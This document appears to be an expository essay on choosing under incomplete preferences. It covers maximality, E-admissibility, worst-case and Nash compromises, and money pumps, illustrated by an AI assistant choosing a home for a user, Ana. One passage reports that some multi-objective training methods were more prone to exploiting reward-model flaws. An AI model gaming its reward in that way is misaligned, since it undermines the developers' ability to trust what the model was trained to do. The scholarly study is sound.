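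## Choosing any option that nothing beats

The unanimity rule needs a default. Suppose Ana's lease has run out, so she has no current home to keep, and the assistant has to put her in one of four homes: the city flat A, the village house B, the suburban flat C or the worse suburban flat D. She ranks only one of the six pairs, C above D, so no home is at least as good as all the others. The assistant can still avoid any home that she ranks below another, which here rules out only D.

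### Maximal options and best options

Amartya Sen distinguished these two aims. A best option is at least as good as every other available option. An option is maximal if the person strictly prefers no other available option to it. When preferences are complete, every maximal option is also best, because an option that is not worse than another is at least as good as it. Ana's list has no best option, but A, B and C are all maximal. D is not, because she prefers C to it.

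A finite list always contains a maximal option. If we start from any home and keep moving to one that Ana strictly prefers, transitivity means we can never return to an earlier home, so we must eventually stop at a home that nothing beats. An assistant that starts at the default and keeps moving this way therefore ends at a maximal option, and the default affects which one.

Sen (1997) points out in *Maximization and the Act of Choice* that people may have to choose before they have finished judging. In *Reason and Justice*, he later disputed the belief that reasoning about a choice is unfinished until it has found a best option. If he is right, an assistant that picks the village house can defend its choice by pointing out that Ana doesn't prefer any other option on the list to it. It should not tell her that the house is the best one.

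Decision theorists call the rule that permits every maximal option *maximality*. Most research on it concerns people who have one utility function and a set of probability distributions. The statistician Peter Walley advocated the rule in that field, though *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* notes that Aumann had already considered it in 1962. The results also apply to Ana, because the weights w and 1 − w on her two scores have the same role in the formulas as the probabilities of two events.

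### Options that some utility ranks first

Levi's rule is stricter and permits only E-admissible options. An option is E-admissible (E for "expectation") if at least one member of the family gives it the highest expected utility among the available options. *Decision-making with E-admissibility given a finite assessment of choices* (2022) describes this as a criterion researchers often favour when a person cannot settle on exact probabilities. The idea is older than Levi's work, and *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) also cites a 1952 paper by the statistician I. J. Good.

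Take Ana's family to be all the weighted averages of her two columns. C is worth 4 at every weight and never comes first, because A or B is always worth at least 5. But it can come first against a single rival:

- Against A alone, C is best when w is at most 0.4.
- Against B alone, C is best when w is at least 0.6.
- Against both, C would need a weight that is at most 0.4 and at least 0.6.

The next table compares the two rules on different lists.

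| Available options | Maximal | E-admissible |
|---|---|---|
| A, C | A, C | A, C |
| B, C | B, C | B, C |
| A, B, C | A, B, C | A, B |
| A, B, C, D | A, B, C | A, B |
| A, B, C and every lottery over them | A, B and every lottery between A and B | the same |

So we cannot find the E-admissible options by comparing two homes at a time. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues make this point in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, using an example with the same structure. One bet pays 1 if an event happens and 0 otherwise, a second bet pays the reverse, and a third option pays 0.4 either way. The probability of the event could be anywhere between 25 and 75 per cent. All three options are maximal, but only the two bets are E-admissible.

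The village house and the damp basement tie at w = 1. If these were the only two homes, the basement would therefore be E-admissible, even though Ana strictly prefers the house. Troffaes avoids this by first removing every option that another one dominates. After that step, every E-admissible option is also maximal.

Ana prefers neither A nor B to C, but Troffaes shows that a lottery over other options can beat an option like C even when no single option does. In his example, one maximal option pays 2.35 whatever happens, but choosing between two of the other options with chances of 20 and 80 per cent has an expected payoff of 2.4 whatever happens. This can't happen to an E-admissible option, because some weight makes it the best option. At that weight, no option in the lottery is worth more than it, so their average isn't either.

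Evren reports a proposal by Yuval Heller that a person should choose only options that would still be maximal if she could also choose any lottery over the available options. For the families of utility functions that Evren studies, which contain all weighted averages of their members, these are exactly the E-admissible options.

In an example from Evren that resembles an assistant's situation, an academic called Klaus has to book a restaurant for a guest and doesn't know whether she prefers meat or vegetarian dishes. One restaurant specialises in each, and a third serves both but less well. Suppose the right specialist is worth 1, the wrong one 0, and the third restaurant 0.4. Klaus can't rank any two of the restaurants, but picking a specialist by coin toss has an expected value of 0.5 whichever the guest prefers, so Levi's rule excludes the third.

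Many hosts would still book the third restaurant, to make sure the guest has something she likes. A defender of Levi's rule can reply that the utilities should already reflect how bad the wrong restaurant would be. If the wrong restaurant would be a disaster, the third is worth more than 0.5 on this scale, and the rule permits it. This reply works only if a lottery's value is the average of its outcomes' values. Someone who accepts Negative Dominance denies this when the outcomes are unranked, so has no reason to exclude the third restaurant or C.

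### Why the weighted averages have to count

Now suppose that the list contains A, B and a new home M, a terraced house in a market town that scores (6, 6). Neither of Ana's two columns puts M first, since A gets 10 on career and B gets 10 on family. But M is the best of the three at every weight from 0.4 to 0.6. Whether Levi's rule permits it depends on how we write down the family:

| Family | E-admissible homes |
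|---|---|
| the two columns | A, B |
| the two columns and their average | A, B, M |
| all weighted averages of the two columns | A, B, M |

All three families represent the same preference, so a rule that is supposed to depend only on Ana's preference should give the same answer for all of them. The usual solution is to apply E-admissibility to the family's convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of its members.

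Benavoli and colleagues define both rules without this step. Their equation (4), which is maximality, keeps every option that no other option dominates on a list of utilities. Their equation (5) keeps every option that comes first on at least one utility in the list. With Ana's two columns as the list, equation (4) permits A, B and M, while equation (5) permits only A and B. If a developer added the average of the two columns as a third utility, equation (4) would still permit all three, and equation (5) would permit M as well. An assistant using equation (5) could therefore rule out a home because of how its developer stored Ana's preferences.

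Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane defend the version without averages in *Coherent Choice Functions under Uncertainty*. They treat choices from whole lists as the basic evidence, and prove that any two different sets of probabilities permit different choices from some list. In Ana's case, their test for whether someone's family contains the weight 0.8 would use three homes that score (2, 2), (2.5, 0) and (0, 10). All three are worth 2 at w = 0.8. The second home is worth more than 2 at any higher weight, and the third is worth more than 2 at any lower weight. So the first home is permitted only if the family contains 0.8 itself.

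Their case against averaging is strongest for beliefs. Suppose someone has two views about whether a railway line will open and whether a school will expand. Each event has a 20 per cent chance on the first view and an 80 per cent chance on the second, and the events are independent on both views. Averaging the views gives each event a 50 per cent chance, but it gives the two together a 34 per cent chance instead of the 25 per cent they would have if they were independent. News that the line has opened would then raise the chance of the school's expansion to 68 per cent, although the news is irrelevant on both views. Someone who averaged the views might therefore pay for information that is useless on either one.

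Averaging two utility functions creates no such problem when the probabilities are known. Troffaes's justification for excluding C also doesn't apply to M. No lottery between A and B beats M, and Ana strictly prefers M to a fair coin toss between them, which scores (5, 5). If Ana kept rejecting compromises like M from longer lists, her choices would be evidence of something her pairwise preferences leave out, and a family of utility functions without the averages could represent it. Without such evidence, an assistant should include the averages.

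### When the two rules agree

In the last row of the first table, the two rules permit the same options. This is an instance of a theorem by Walley, which Schervish and colleagues restate and extend. If the set of options contains every mixture of its members, and the set of probabilities is closed and convex, then maximality and E-admissibility coincide. Evren proves a version for utilities, where one option beats another if every function in a closed and bounded family rates it higher. The proof uses a separating surface again. Take an option m that nothing beats:

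1. For every other option, list its gains over m, with one number for each utility function.
2. Mixing two options also mixes their lists of gains, so the lists form a convex set.
3. No list consists entirely of positive numbers, because an option with such a list would beat m.
4. The lists therefore do not overlap with the region where all the numbers are positive. That region is convex too, so a flat surface separates the two sets. The surface supplies a weight for each utility function, none of them negative, such that the weighted sum of the gains is never above zero.
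5. Averaging the utility functions with these weights gives a function in the convex hull. No option has a higher expected utility than m according to this function, so m is E-admissible.

The converse also holds, because if some function rates m at least as high as every other option, no other option can score higher than m on every function.

When Ana can choose any lottery over A, B and C, the coin toss beats C, so C is eliminated. A lottery that gives A with probability p and B with probability 1 − p scores (10p, 10 − 10p), and nothing beats it. At w = 0.5, every such lottery is worth 5 and no option is worth more, so they are all E-admissible too. Ana strictly prefers one option to another if it is better in one column and tied in the other, so her case needs Troffaes's step of removing dominated options first.

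The theorem can fail if the family is missing part of its boundary. Schervish and colleagues give an example with three options and three possible events. One option could tie for best only along one stretch of the boundary of the set of probabilities, which ends where the events have probabilities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. The set excludes this whole stretch, so the option is not E-admissible. It is still maximal because no mixture of the other two options beats it at every probability in the set. Adding only the end point makes it E-admissible without changing any pairwise preference. An assistant's developers can ignore this, since nobody can measure a person's family precisely enough to include or exclude a single point.

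### Consistency across different lists

Economists and philosophers judge rules like these partly by how the permitted options change when the list changes. The next table gives six conditions for finite lists, with the weighted averages counted as part of Ana's family.

| Condition | Maximality | E-admissibility |
|---|---|---|
| Adding options never makes a rejected option acceptable (Sen's condition alpha). | yes | yes |
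| Removing some rejected options never makes another rejected option acceptable (Aizerman's condition). | yes | yes |
| Narrowing down part of the list first does not affect the final result (path independence). | yes | yes |
| An option that is acceptable against each rival alone is acceptable against all of them together. | yes | no |
| An option that is unacceptable when lotteries over the list are available is also unacceptable without them. | no | yes |
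| If two options are both acceptable, adding a third leaves both acceptable or neither. | no | no |

Alpha holds because a rejected option has a rival that beats it, or, under Levi's rule, a better rival at every weight, and adding more homes doesn't remove those rivals. Aizerman's condition holds because the rivals can always be chosen from the acceptable options. If D loses to some home, it also loses to a maximal one, and the top home at any weight is always E-admissible, apart from ties.

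Benavoli and colleagues call path independence a minimal requirement of rationality. It requires that C(S ∪ T) = C(C(S) ∪ T), where C gives the acceptable options from a list and S ∪ T combines two lists. This matters when an assistant reads property adverts one page at a time. For each weight, the best home overall is the best of the page winners, so the assistant can shorten each page separately and reach the same final shortlist whatever order it reads the pages in.

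However, the assistant has to keep every acceptable home from each page. Suppose it keeps only one. It compares A with C and keeps A, then compares A with D and keeps D. Each pick is acceptable under both rules, but Ana ends up in D even though she prefers C and could have had it.

The rules differ in two rows because of C. Under Levi's rule, Ana may choose C over A alone or over B alone, but not when both are available, so the rule fails the fourth condition. Under maximality, she may choose C from the three homes, but not when the coin toss is also available, so the rule fails the fifth condition, which Seidenfeld and colleagues treat as an axiom. No rule can satisfy both conditions if Ana prefers the toss to C and may choose C over either home alone, because the fourth then requires that she may choose C from the three homes and the fifth requires that she may not.

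Both rules fail the last condition because of the missing preferences. A and B are both acceptable when they are the only homes. If the landlord adds the cheaper flat A+, A becomes unacceptable but B remains acceptable. A person with complete preferences could not choose this way, because she would regard A and B as equally good, so anything that beat one would beat the other.

*Archimedean Choice Functions* (2020) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for a pattern of choices to come from either rule when a person has a set of probability models. In principle, a tester could use conditions like these to work out which rule an assistant follows by seeing which options it regards as acceptable on many lists. The tester would learn much less from its final picks alone.

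### How much the rules permit

The stricter a person's family is about trade-offs, the fewer options either rule permits. With the homes A, B, C and D, the permitted options are:

| Weights on career in the family | Maximal | E-admissible |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | A, B, C | A, B |
| 0.35 to 0.65 | A, B, C | A, B |
| 0.45 to 0.65 | A, B | A, B |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | A | A |

An assistant that only has to choose a maximal option has a lot of freedom when the family contains many different utility functions. Suppose a list has 100 homes, and each home's score on each function is random and independent of its other scores. On average, about 5 of the homes are maximal with two functions, 14 with three and 44 with five.

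E-admissibility narrows the list further but takes more work. Troffaes counts n² − n comparisons to find the maximal options among n, which is 20 for Ana's original five homes. Finding the E-admissible homes means solving one optimisation problem per home, to check whether any weight puts it first. Either method can be impractical for very long lists. *Skeptical inferences in multi-label ranking with sets of probabilities* (2022) studies systems whose options are whole rankings, and ten items can be ranked in more than 3.6 million ways. The paper describes E-admissibility as the harder of the two to compute.

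### Permitted choices that serve Ana badly

If Ana has a single true utility function that nobody knows exactly, and her family of utility functions contains it, both rules are guaranteed to permit the option that is best for her. But the assistant picks only one of the permitted homes, and it may not pick the best one. If Ana's true weight on career is 0.2, B is worth 8 to her, C is worth 4 and A is worth 2. Levi's rule permits A and forbids C, even though C is worth twice as much to her.

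His rule can also require a move that Ana has no reason to want. Suppose she already lives in C, and both A and B are available. The unanimity rule leaves her where she is, and maximality allows an assistant to do the same. An assistant limited to E-admissible homes must move her to A or B, although she prefers neither to C. If the landlord of B withdraws the offer, staying in C becomes acceptable again. This seems a poor way to treat someone who is content with her home, unless she would welcome the coin toss.

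Both rules can permit extreme trade-offs. Consider a flat next to Ana's office but a day's journey from her children, which scores (12, −100). Compared with A+, it gains one career point and loses 101 family points. Both rules permit it because it is the best home at any career weight above about 0.99. If the set of weightings stopped at 0.99, A+ would beat it and both rules would forbid it. An assistant's worst permitted choice can therefore depend on the least plausible weighting its developers include, so they should check those weightings especially carefully.

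The assistant could avoid most of these problems by showing Ana the shortlist and letting her pick. Maximality suits this purpose better than E-admissibility because it leaves C on the list for her to consider. If the assistant has to pick by itself, neither rule helps it decide between A and B. Sen adds that people's preferences can depend on how a choice comes about, including who makes it. Ana might happily pick A over B herself but object if an assistant picked A for her.

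## Settling on one utility or one compromise

Suppose Ana has told the assistant to find a home and sign the lease. It then has to pick one of A, B and C, although her preferences permit more than one. It can choose by adding something to her preferences, such as a weight, a random draw or a formula that combines her two scores. Whoever supplies the addition decides something Ana left open.

### Six ways to pick

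Let u₁ be the career-heavy score and u₂ the family-heavy score. The city flat A scores (10, 0), the village house B scores (0, 10), and the suburban flat C scores (4, 4). If the assistant does nothing, Ana ends up in D, a worse suburban flat that scores (3, 3).

| Rule | Formula | Pick from A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weighting | highest w·u₁ + (1 − w)·u₂ | A if w is above 0.5, B if it is below, a tie at 0.5 |
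| Random member | draw a weight, then take the best home at that weight | A or B, with even odds if all weights are equally likely |
| Best worst case | highest value of the lower score | C (4, against 0 for A and B) |
| Smallest maximum regret | smallest value of the larger shortfall from the best available score | C (6, against 10 for A and B) |
| Nash bargaining from D | highest (u₁ − 3)·(u₂ − 3), if both gains are positive | C, or a fair coin toss between A and B if lotteries are allowed |
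| Ana decides | none | whichever she picks |

AI systems with several objectives usually combine them using fixed weights. *Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences* (Cherukuri and Lala, 2025) formulates this as maximising a weighted sum for some weights from an admissible set. The formula allows any weights in the set, so whoever picks the weights also picks between A and B.

Drawing a member at random avoids favouring one weighting, but adding a redundant member to the family changes the odds.

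Regret measures how far a home falls short of the best available home in the same column. C is six points short in both columns, while A is ten points short on family and B is ten points short on career.

The mathematician John Nash proposed his formula in 1950 for two people who bargain over a deal and get a fallback if they fail to agree. Here Ana's two weightings take the place of the two people. Among the three homes, only C beats D in both columns, but Nash assumed that the parties could also agree on a lottery. A fair coin toss between A and B scores (5, 5), which gives gains of 2 and 2 over D and a product of 4, compared with 1 for C.

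If lotteries are allowed, the worst-case and regret rules also switch from C to the coin toss, whose lower score and regret are both 5. So all three compromise rules favour C only when the assistant cannot toss a coin. Someone who accepts Negative Dominance may see no reason to prefer the toss, and in her case the assistant should apply the rules only to the homes.

### Changing the numbers without changing Ana

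A rule that depends only on Ana's preferences should give the same result when we add a constant to a column or multiply it by a positive number, since neither changes her preferences. The next table changes the career-heavy column in two ways.

| Rule | Original scores | Add 5 to career | Divide career by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | A and B tie | A and B tie | B |
| Random weight, all equally likely | A with a 50% chance | A with a 50% chance | A with a 9% chance |
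| Best worst case | C | B | C |
| Smallest maximum regret | C | C | B |
| Nash bargaining from D, with lotteries | fair coin toss | fair coin toss | fair coin toss |

If we add 5 to every career score, the homes score (15, 0), (5, 10) and (9, 4). The lower scores are now 0, 5 and 4, so the worst-case rule picks B. Regret does not change, because the best career score also rises by 5.

If we divide the career scores by 10, A scores (1, 0), B scores (0, 10) and C scores (0.4, 4). The maximum regret from choosing B is now one point, because the career scores range only from 0 to 1. With equal weights, the average scores are 0.5 for A, 5 for B and 2.2 for C.

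Rescaling each column so that the worst available home scores 0 and the best scores 1 removes both of these changes, but it makes the answer depend on which homes are on the list. Suppose a flat above Ana's office comes on the market, at (20, −10). On the new scale, A scores (0.5, 0.5), C scores (0.2, 0.7), and the others each score 0 in one column. The worst-case rule now picks A, although it picked C before and nobody has chosen the new flat.

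The regret rule makes the same switch without rescaling. The best career score is now 20, so A's largest regret is 10, C's is 16, and B and the new flat both have 20. Home A was rejected before and is now acceptable only because the list got longer, which violates Sen's condition alpha. The developer could instead fix the scale by using the best and worst homes in the whole country, but then the developer would be deciding how many family points a career point is worth, which Ana has not decided.

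Rescaling a column doesn't change which option Nash's formula picks, because the formula uses only gains over the fallback. Adding a constant to a column raises the fallback by the same amount, and multiplying a column by ten multiplies every product by ten. The choice does depend on the fallback. If Ana would otherwise end up in a home that scores (5, 1), the product is (10p − 5)·(9 − 10p) for a lottery that gives A with probability p and B otherwise. This is highest at p = 0.7, so a fallback that favours her career makes the city flat more likely. If she already lives in B, no option raises both scores, and she stays there. The question of who sets the default therefore arises here, as it does with the unanimity rule.

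The result of Nash's formula also changes when we add redundant members to the family. If we add the average at w = 0.9 as a third party to the bargain, the best chance of A rises from 50 to about 56 per cent. The worst-case and regret rules ignore such additions, provided the scales stay fixed, because an average's score is never below the lower of the two columns' scores and its regret is never above the higher of their regrets. So a developer who uses Nash's formula should apply it to the smallest family that represents Ana's preferences, which is her two columns.

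### Caution as a way to complete a preference

Economists have developed the worst-case rule further than the others in this setting, because they can derive it from a principle about what to do when in doubt. Maccheroni (2002), in *Maxmin under risk*, set out the conditions under which a person's choices among lotteries follow the rule

L ≽ M exactly when the lowest EUᵤ(L) in the family is at least as high as the lowest EUᵤ(M).

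Maccheroni describes a conservative person who is unsure how to value outcomes, so she considers many expected utilities and acts on the lowest. Her preferences are complete, so her choices fix how the utility functions compare in scale. If she takes C over B, a family of utility functions with 5 added to its career column predicts her choice wrongly. Ana has no ranking of B and C to fix the scales, so an assistant that applies this rule to her must choose them itself.

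Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2010), in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, explain how a person with incomplete preferences might arrive at a worst-case rule. They call a choice objectively rational if she can convince others that it is right, and subjectively rational if others cannot convince her that it is wrong. The rankings she can justify to others may have gaps, but her final ranking is complete because she eventually has to decide.

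Their family contains probabilities, and there is only one utility function. Suppose that a house is worth 10 to someone if a railway line opens and 0 if it does not, and that the evidence puts the chance between 30 and 60 per cent. The house has an expected utility between 3 and 6. She can justify taking it over a home that is certainly worth 2, but she cannot justify either choice when the other home is certainly worth 4. Two axioms connect what she can justify to what she finally does:

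- *Consistency.* If she can justify ranking one option at least as high as another, her final ranking does the same.
- *Caution.* If she cannot justify ranking an uncertain option at least as high as a certain one, her final ranking puts the certain one at least as high.

Given standard axioms for each ranking, these two conditions hold if and only if one set of probabilities and one utility function describe both rankings. She can justify choosing one option over another when its expected utility is at least as high under every probability in the set. Her final ranking orders options by their lowest expected utility across the set. The house's lowest is 3, so she takes the home worth 4.

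The final ranking does not have to satisfy full independence. Gilboa and colleagues imagine two bets that pay 1 in opposite circumstances, with no evidence about which circumstance is more likely. A person may call the bets equally good. But tossing a coin to choose between them gives a one-half chance of winning in either circumstance, so she could reasonably prefer the toss to either bet, which independence forbids.

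Gilboa and colleagues concede that Caution is a demanding axiom and that many people find worst-case evaluation unreasonable. Without Caution, the final ranking can use any subset of the original probabilities. If the ranking also satisfies full independence, that subset has a single member. The fixed weighting and the worst case are therefore two extremes, and a person can choose a position between them by considering only part of the set.

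The same theory for tastes comes from Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva (2015), in *Cautious Expected Utility and the Certainty Effect*. It covers lotteries over money. For each utility function u in the family, the certainty equivalent c(L, u) is the guaranteed sum that u rates exactly as high as the lottery L. The value of the lottery is the lowest of these sums:

V(L) = the lowest c(L, u) over all u in the family.

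Suppose a person has two utility functions, the amount of money and its square root, and is offered a 50 per cent chance of $100. The first function gives the gamble a certainty equivalent of $50. The second gives it an expected utility of 5, so its certainty equivalent is 5² = $25. If she is cautious, she values the gamble at the lower figure, $25, and prefers a sure $45, although the first function rates the gamble higher.

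Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues derive the formula from the rule "when in doubt, go with certainty". They prove that an incomplete preference that satisfies the other axioms has exactly one cautious completion, which the formula describes using the same family of utility functions. If every function rates the lottery at least as high as a sum x, the completion has to keep that ranking. If even one function rates the lottery lower, the person is in doubt or prefers x, so she takes x. The lottery is therefore worth the largest sum that every function rates no higher than the lottery, which is the lowest certainty equivalent.

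Certainty equivalents are sums of money, so rescaling a utility function does not change them, which solves the problem in Maccheroni's formula. Using them also explains a well-known departure from independence. In an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, 80 per cent of 95 people chose a sure 3,000 over an 80 per cent chance of 4,000. More than half of the participants made that choice and also chose a 20 per cent chance of 4,000 over a 25 per cent chance of 3,000. Independence rules out this combination because the second pair of options is the first with each chance of winning cut to a quarter.

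Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues reproduce the pattern with two utility functions. The 80 per cent gamble is worth about 2,904, less than the sure 3,000. In the second comparison, the riskier gamble is worth more, about 535 against 530. The function that gives the lowest value differs between the two comparisons. Caution lowers the value of a gamble but never that of a sure sum.

Their completion also preserves information that a single Aumann utility loses. We can recover the original rankings by keeping only those that still hold when both lotteries are mixed with any third lottery in the same proportions. But the completion can be extreme. If a person's family contains every function that rises with money, the 50 per cent chance of $100 is worth nothing to her, because some functions put almost all the value on the first few cents. They also prove that, in general, a person who can rank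 fewer lotteries with confidence is more risk averse. An assistant that completes Ana's preferences in this way would therefore treat her indecision as a dislike of risk.

Neither theory covers Ana's choice between A and B. Gilboa and colleagues assume that the person can rank all certain outcomes, and Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues consider only money, where more is always better. Ana cannot rank two homes that she could have for certain, so choosing the certain option does not help her.

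We could try to use money as a common measure for her homes. As before, let one price cut add a point to both scores. For each column, we can then count how many cuts would make D exactly as good as another home. For A, the number is 7 in the career-heavy column and −3 in the family-heavy column, where D would have to become more expensive. The lowest numbers are −3 for both A and B and 1 for C, so the cautious choice is C, however the columns are scaled. But if we start from a home that scores (1, 6) instead of D, the lowest numbers are −6 for A, −1 for B and −2 for C, and the cautious choice is B. Measuring in money removes the arbitrary scale, but the result depends on an arbitrary reference home.

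In both theories, the person whose preferences have gaps also fills them. If the assistant signs for C to avoid the worst case, the caution is the assistant's, and Ana can fairly object that she never asked for it.

### Who sets the weights

A developer who fixes the weights makes a value judgement for every user, even if nobody discusses it. In the liver allocation study that Wang describes, one possible rule ranks patients by medical urgency minus a fixed penalty for distance from the donor's hospital. Once someone has set the penalty, the rule determines which patient gets each organ, and no individual case looks hard. The hard choice is the size of the penalty, which the researchers left to policymakers. Software for individuals rarely separates choosing the weights from applying them.

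*One Model for All* (2026) makes the same complaint about language models, describing the standard training method as committing to a single "developer-chosen average preference". It proposes training a model once so that users can then choose their own trade-offs, such as between helpfulness and conciseness or between safety and creativity.

*Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) puts the weights into the request as plain text, such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", and adds an instruction to favour the objective with the higher weight when they conflict. *MATO* (2026) predicts the next word separately for each objective, combines the predictions according to the target weights, and adjusts the balance as the text develops.

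*MATO* also compares the alternatives. Methods that train a model for different weights responded smoothly when the weights changed, but their answers were generally worse, and they were more prone to exploit flaws in the reward models. Methods that only put the weights in the prompt gave good answers but responded poorly to changes in the weights, possibly because a single prompt makes it hard for a model to capture how much each objective matters. A user who asks for 80 per cent weight on one objective may therefore get the same answer as a user who asks for 60.

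Even if a system followed the numbers exactly, someone like Ana would face two problems. First, what "80 per cent career" means depends on the scale of the career score, which the developer chose. If the developer divides that score by ten, the system picks the village house by 2 points to 0.8, even with a weight of 0.8 on career. Second, Ana has no exact weight to enter. Moving a slider from 0.49 to 0.51 switches the system's pick from the village to the city, and no setting gives her C. It would be more useful to show her the homes she would get at several settings and let her choose among them.

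Some weights also shouldn't be left entirely to the user. Ana can weigh her career against her family as she likes, but harmlessness also protects other people. A developer could fix a range of acceptable weights and let each user choose a point within it. The developer would be responsible for the range, and the user for the choice within it.

### Settling a choice by commitment

Ruth Chang argues in *Hard Choices* (2017) that the most important hard choices are hard because the options are on a par, not because people lack information or the options are incomparable. In *Human in the Loop!*, she accepts that a machine may flip a coin when it faces uncertainty, incomparable options or a vague concept, at least as far as the options themselves are concerned. But she holds that a coin flip is never permissible on the basis that options are on a par. If A and B are on a par for Ana, Chang's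 view rules out both the random draw and Nash's coin toss as ways to settle the choice for her.

Chang thinks Ana should commit to one of the homes and so give herself a new reason to live there. A machine can't create that reason for her, so when it reaches a hard choice it should stop and wait for her. But Chang does not want to limit machines to giving advice. She points out that algorithms already decide what news people see and who gets a mortgage, and she expects machines to make many more choices for people.

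In *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview in the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, the interviewer objects that even if AI systems handle hard choices badly, they would go wrong only in those cases, so most of their decisions would still be fine. Chang answers with the example of well-meaning parents who choose their child's career, spouse and city. None of these choices has to be bad, but the child becomes the person the parents wanted. An AI that settled hard choices for millions of people would do this on a much larger scale.

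The example is persuasive for careers and marriages, because those choices shape who a person is. It is less persuasive for small choices such as where to go on holiday. Wang, unlike Chang, sees nothing wrong with picking arbitrarily in those cases. Wang also doubts that a theory about reasons applies to systems that, as far as we know, do not respond to reasons. But both agree that a coin flip is a poor substitute for deliberation when the stakes are high.

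Wang takes the possibility of an AI settling hard choices itself more seriously than Chang does. Some systems can already modify their own reward models to a limited extent, but only within rules that people wrote for their own purposes, so the result would still reflect the designers' aims. Wang adds that an AI whose objectives change would be harder to interpret, and that people should perhaps always make some trade-offs themselves. The main argument for letting an AI settle hard choices itself is that it is hard to hold an agent responsible for a random choice, because the choice does not come from the agent's own state. This matters only if an AI can be accountable for its choices, which most philosophers seem to doubt.

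If Ana does commit, the assistant learns more than one ranking. Suppose she now regards A as at least as good as B. Under the axioms, only weights of at least 0.5 on career remain in her family. At all of these weights, A is worth at least 5 and C is worth 4, so the assistant can infer, without asking, that she also prefers A to C. That inference would be a mistake if she picked A only to get the decision over with, so the assistant should ask whether she actually regards A as at least as good as B.

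## Sequences of choices

An assistant that respects Ana's preferences at every step can still leave her worse off. Suppose she lives in the cheaper city flat A+, which scores (11, 1), and a landlord offers to swap it for the village house B, which scores (0, 10). She ranks neither home above the other, so the assistant may accept. The landlord then offers to swap B for A, the same flat at a higher price, which scores (10, 0). She doesn't rank those two either, so the assistant may accept again. Ana is then back in her original flat, paying more for it.

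The landlord can keep going. If the flat loses another point in each column every time, the assistant can make the round trip ten times before Ana prefers to stay in the village. By then she has lost ten points in each column. If the village house gets more expensive at the same pace, there is no limit to her losses.

### Being allowed to lose and being forced to lose

Philosophers call this kind of argument a money pump. It aims to show that a pattern of preferences is irrational by describing offers that lead someone to pay for what she could have kept for free. The classic target is cyclic preferences, where someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A may pay a little for each swap and end up where she began. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) gives a money pump against incomplete preferences.

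He calls a money pump forcing if rationality requires the person to go along with it at every step, and non-forcing if going along is never irrational but she could also rationally refuse at some step. Ana's two swaps are non-forcing because she might keep the village house. They are also a poor way to exploit her, since the landlord may end up only trading B for A+.

Gustafsson still thinks that the swap from A+ to B is irrational if Ana knows both offers in advance. Applied to her, his argument goes like this:

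1. Making both swaps is irrational, because she ends up with A when she could have kept A+.
2. If a sequence of choices is irrational, and the person's preferences and beliefs are not, then at least one choice in it is irrational.
3. Swapping B for A is not irrational. By then A+ is gone, and only the options that remain should matter. Gustafsson calls this Decision-Tree Separability.
4. So if she makes both swaps, the mistake is giving up A+ for B.
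5. Whether a choice is rational cannot depend on what she will in fact do later. So giving up A+ is irrational even if she would go on to keep B.

This gives a rule of precaution. If going on could bring Ana something worse than what she can have now, and could not bring her anything she prefers to it, she should stop. The rule protects her from the two swaps, but Gustafsson shows that it exposes her to a forcing money pump. Suppose she lives in A+ and knows that these four offers are coming:

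| Offer | If she accepts | If she declines |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, the flat after one price rise (10, 0) | offer 2 |
| 2 | the flat after two price rises (9, −1) | offer 3 |
| 3 | village house B (0, 10) | offer 4 |
| 4 | the village house after a price rise (−1, 9) | she keeps A+ (11, 1) |

She reasons backwards from the last offer. At offer 4 she ranks neither option above the other, so she might do either. If she declined offer 3, she could end up with the more expensive village house, which is worse than B, and could not end up with anything she prefers to B, so she would accept B. At offer 2 she is in effect choosing between the flat at (9, −1) and B, and she might take either. If she declined offer 1, she could end up with the flat at (9, −1), which is worse than A, and could not end up with anything she prefers to A. So she accepts A, although she could have kept A+ by declining all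 four offers.

Working backwards usually assumes that a person would still choose rationally after making an irrational choice. Gustafsson shows that his argument only needs Ana to choose rationally at offers she can reach without an irrational choice. He also assumes that gaps survive a small price rise on either side, as Ana's do. His last assumption is that if preferences would force someone to act irrationally in even one possible situation, those preferences are irrational in every situation. His argument therefore doesn't depend on how likely anyone is to make Ana these four offers, but that likelihood matters to a developer who wants to know how much an assistant will cost Ana.

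Step 2 is hard to accept for someone whose preferences come from a set of utility functions. The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz, whose objection Gustafsson discusses, points out that each swap can be an improvement on some utility function in the set even if no function counts both together as an improvement. In Ana's case, the family-heavy column ranks B above A+, and the career-heavy column ranks A above B, but both rank A+ above A. Making both swaps is therefore irrational, although neither swap is irrational on its own. Gustafsson replies that a ban on such sequences is useless if nothing at any one moment steers her away from completing one.

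### Rules that remember what she passed up

A simple rule prevents either set of offers from making Ana worse off. Her assistant can refuse any option that is worse than one it has already turned down for her. After it gives up A+ for B, it refuses A, because A is worse than A+. With the four offers, it declines the more expensive flats because it can keep A+. It then either accepts B or moves on to the fourth offer, where it refuses the more expensive village house and keeps A+.

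The rule violates Decision-Tree Separability, since A+ affects the choice between B and A even after A+ is no longer available. Gustafsson regards A+ as a sunk cost by then. But ignoring sunk costs is good advice because considering them usually makes people act against their current preferences. The rule only chooses between two homes that Ana does not rank, so following it never makes her give up something she prefers. There seems to be no reason she should not use her memory to choose between them.

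The forum post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* raises a similar objection to the argument against cyclic preferences. The objection is weaker there, because Gustafsson also describes money pumps that exploit people with cyclic preferences even when they foresee every offer.

The simple rule does not cover every case. Suppose Ana can visit only one of two estate agents. The first has A and B, and the second has A+ and the more expensive village house at (−1, 9). If she visits the first, she may take A, although she could have had A+. If she visits the second, she may take the more expensive house, although she could have had B. The rule does not apply because it concerns homes she has turned down, and she has turned down only an agent. Precaution does not help, because either visit could end badly.

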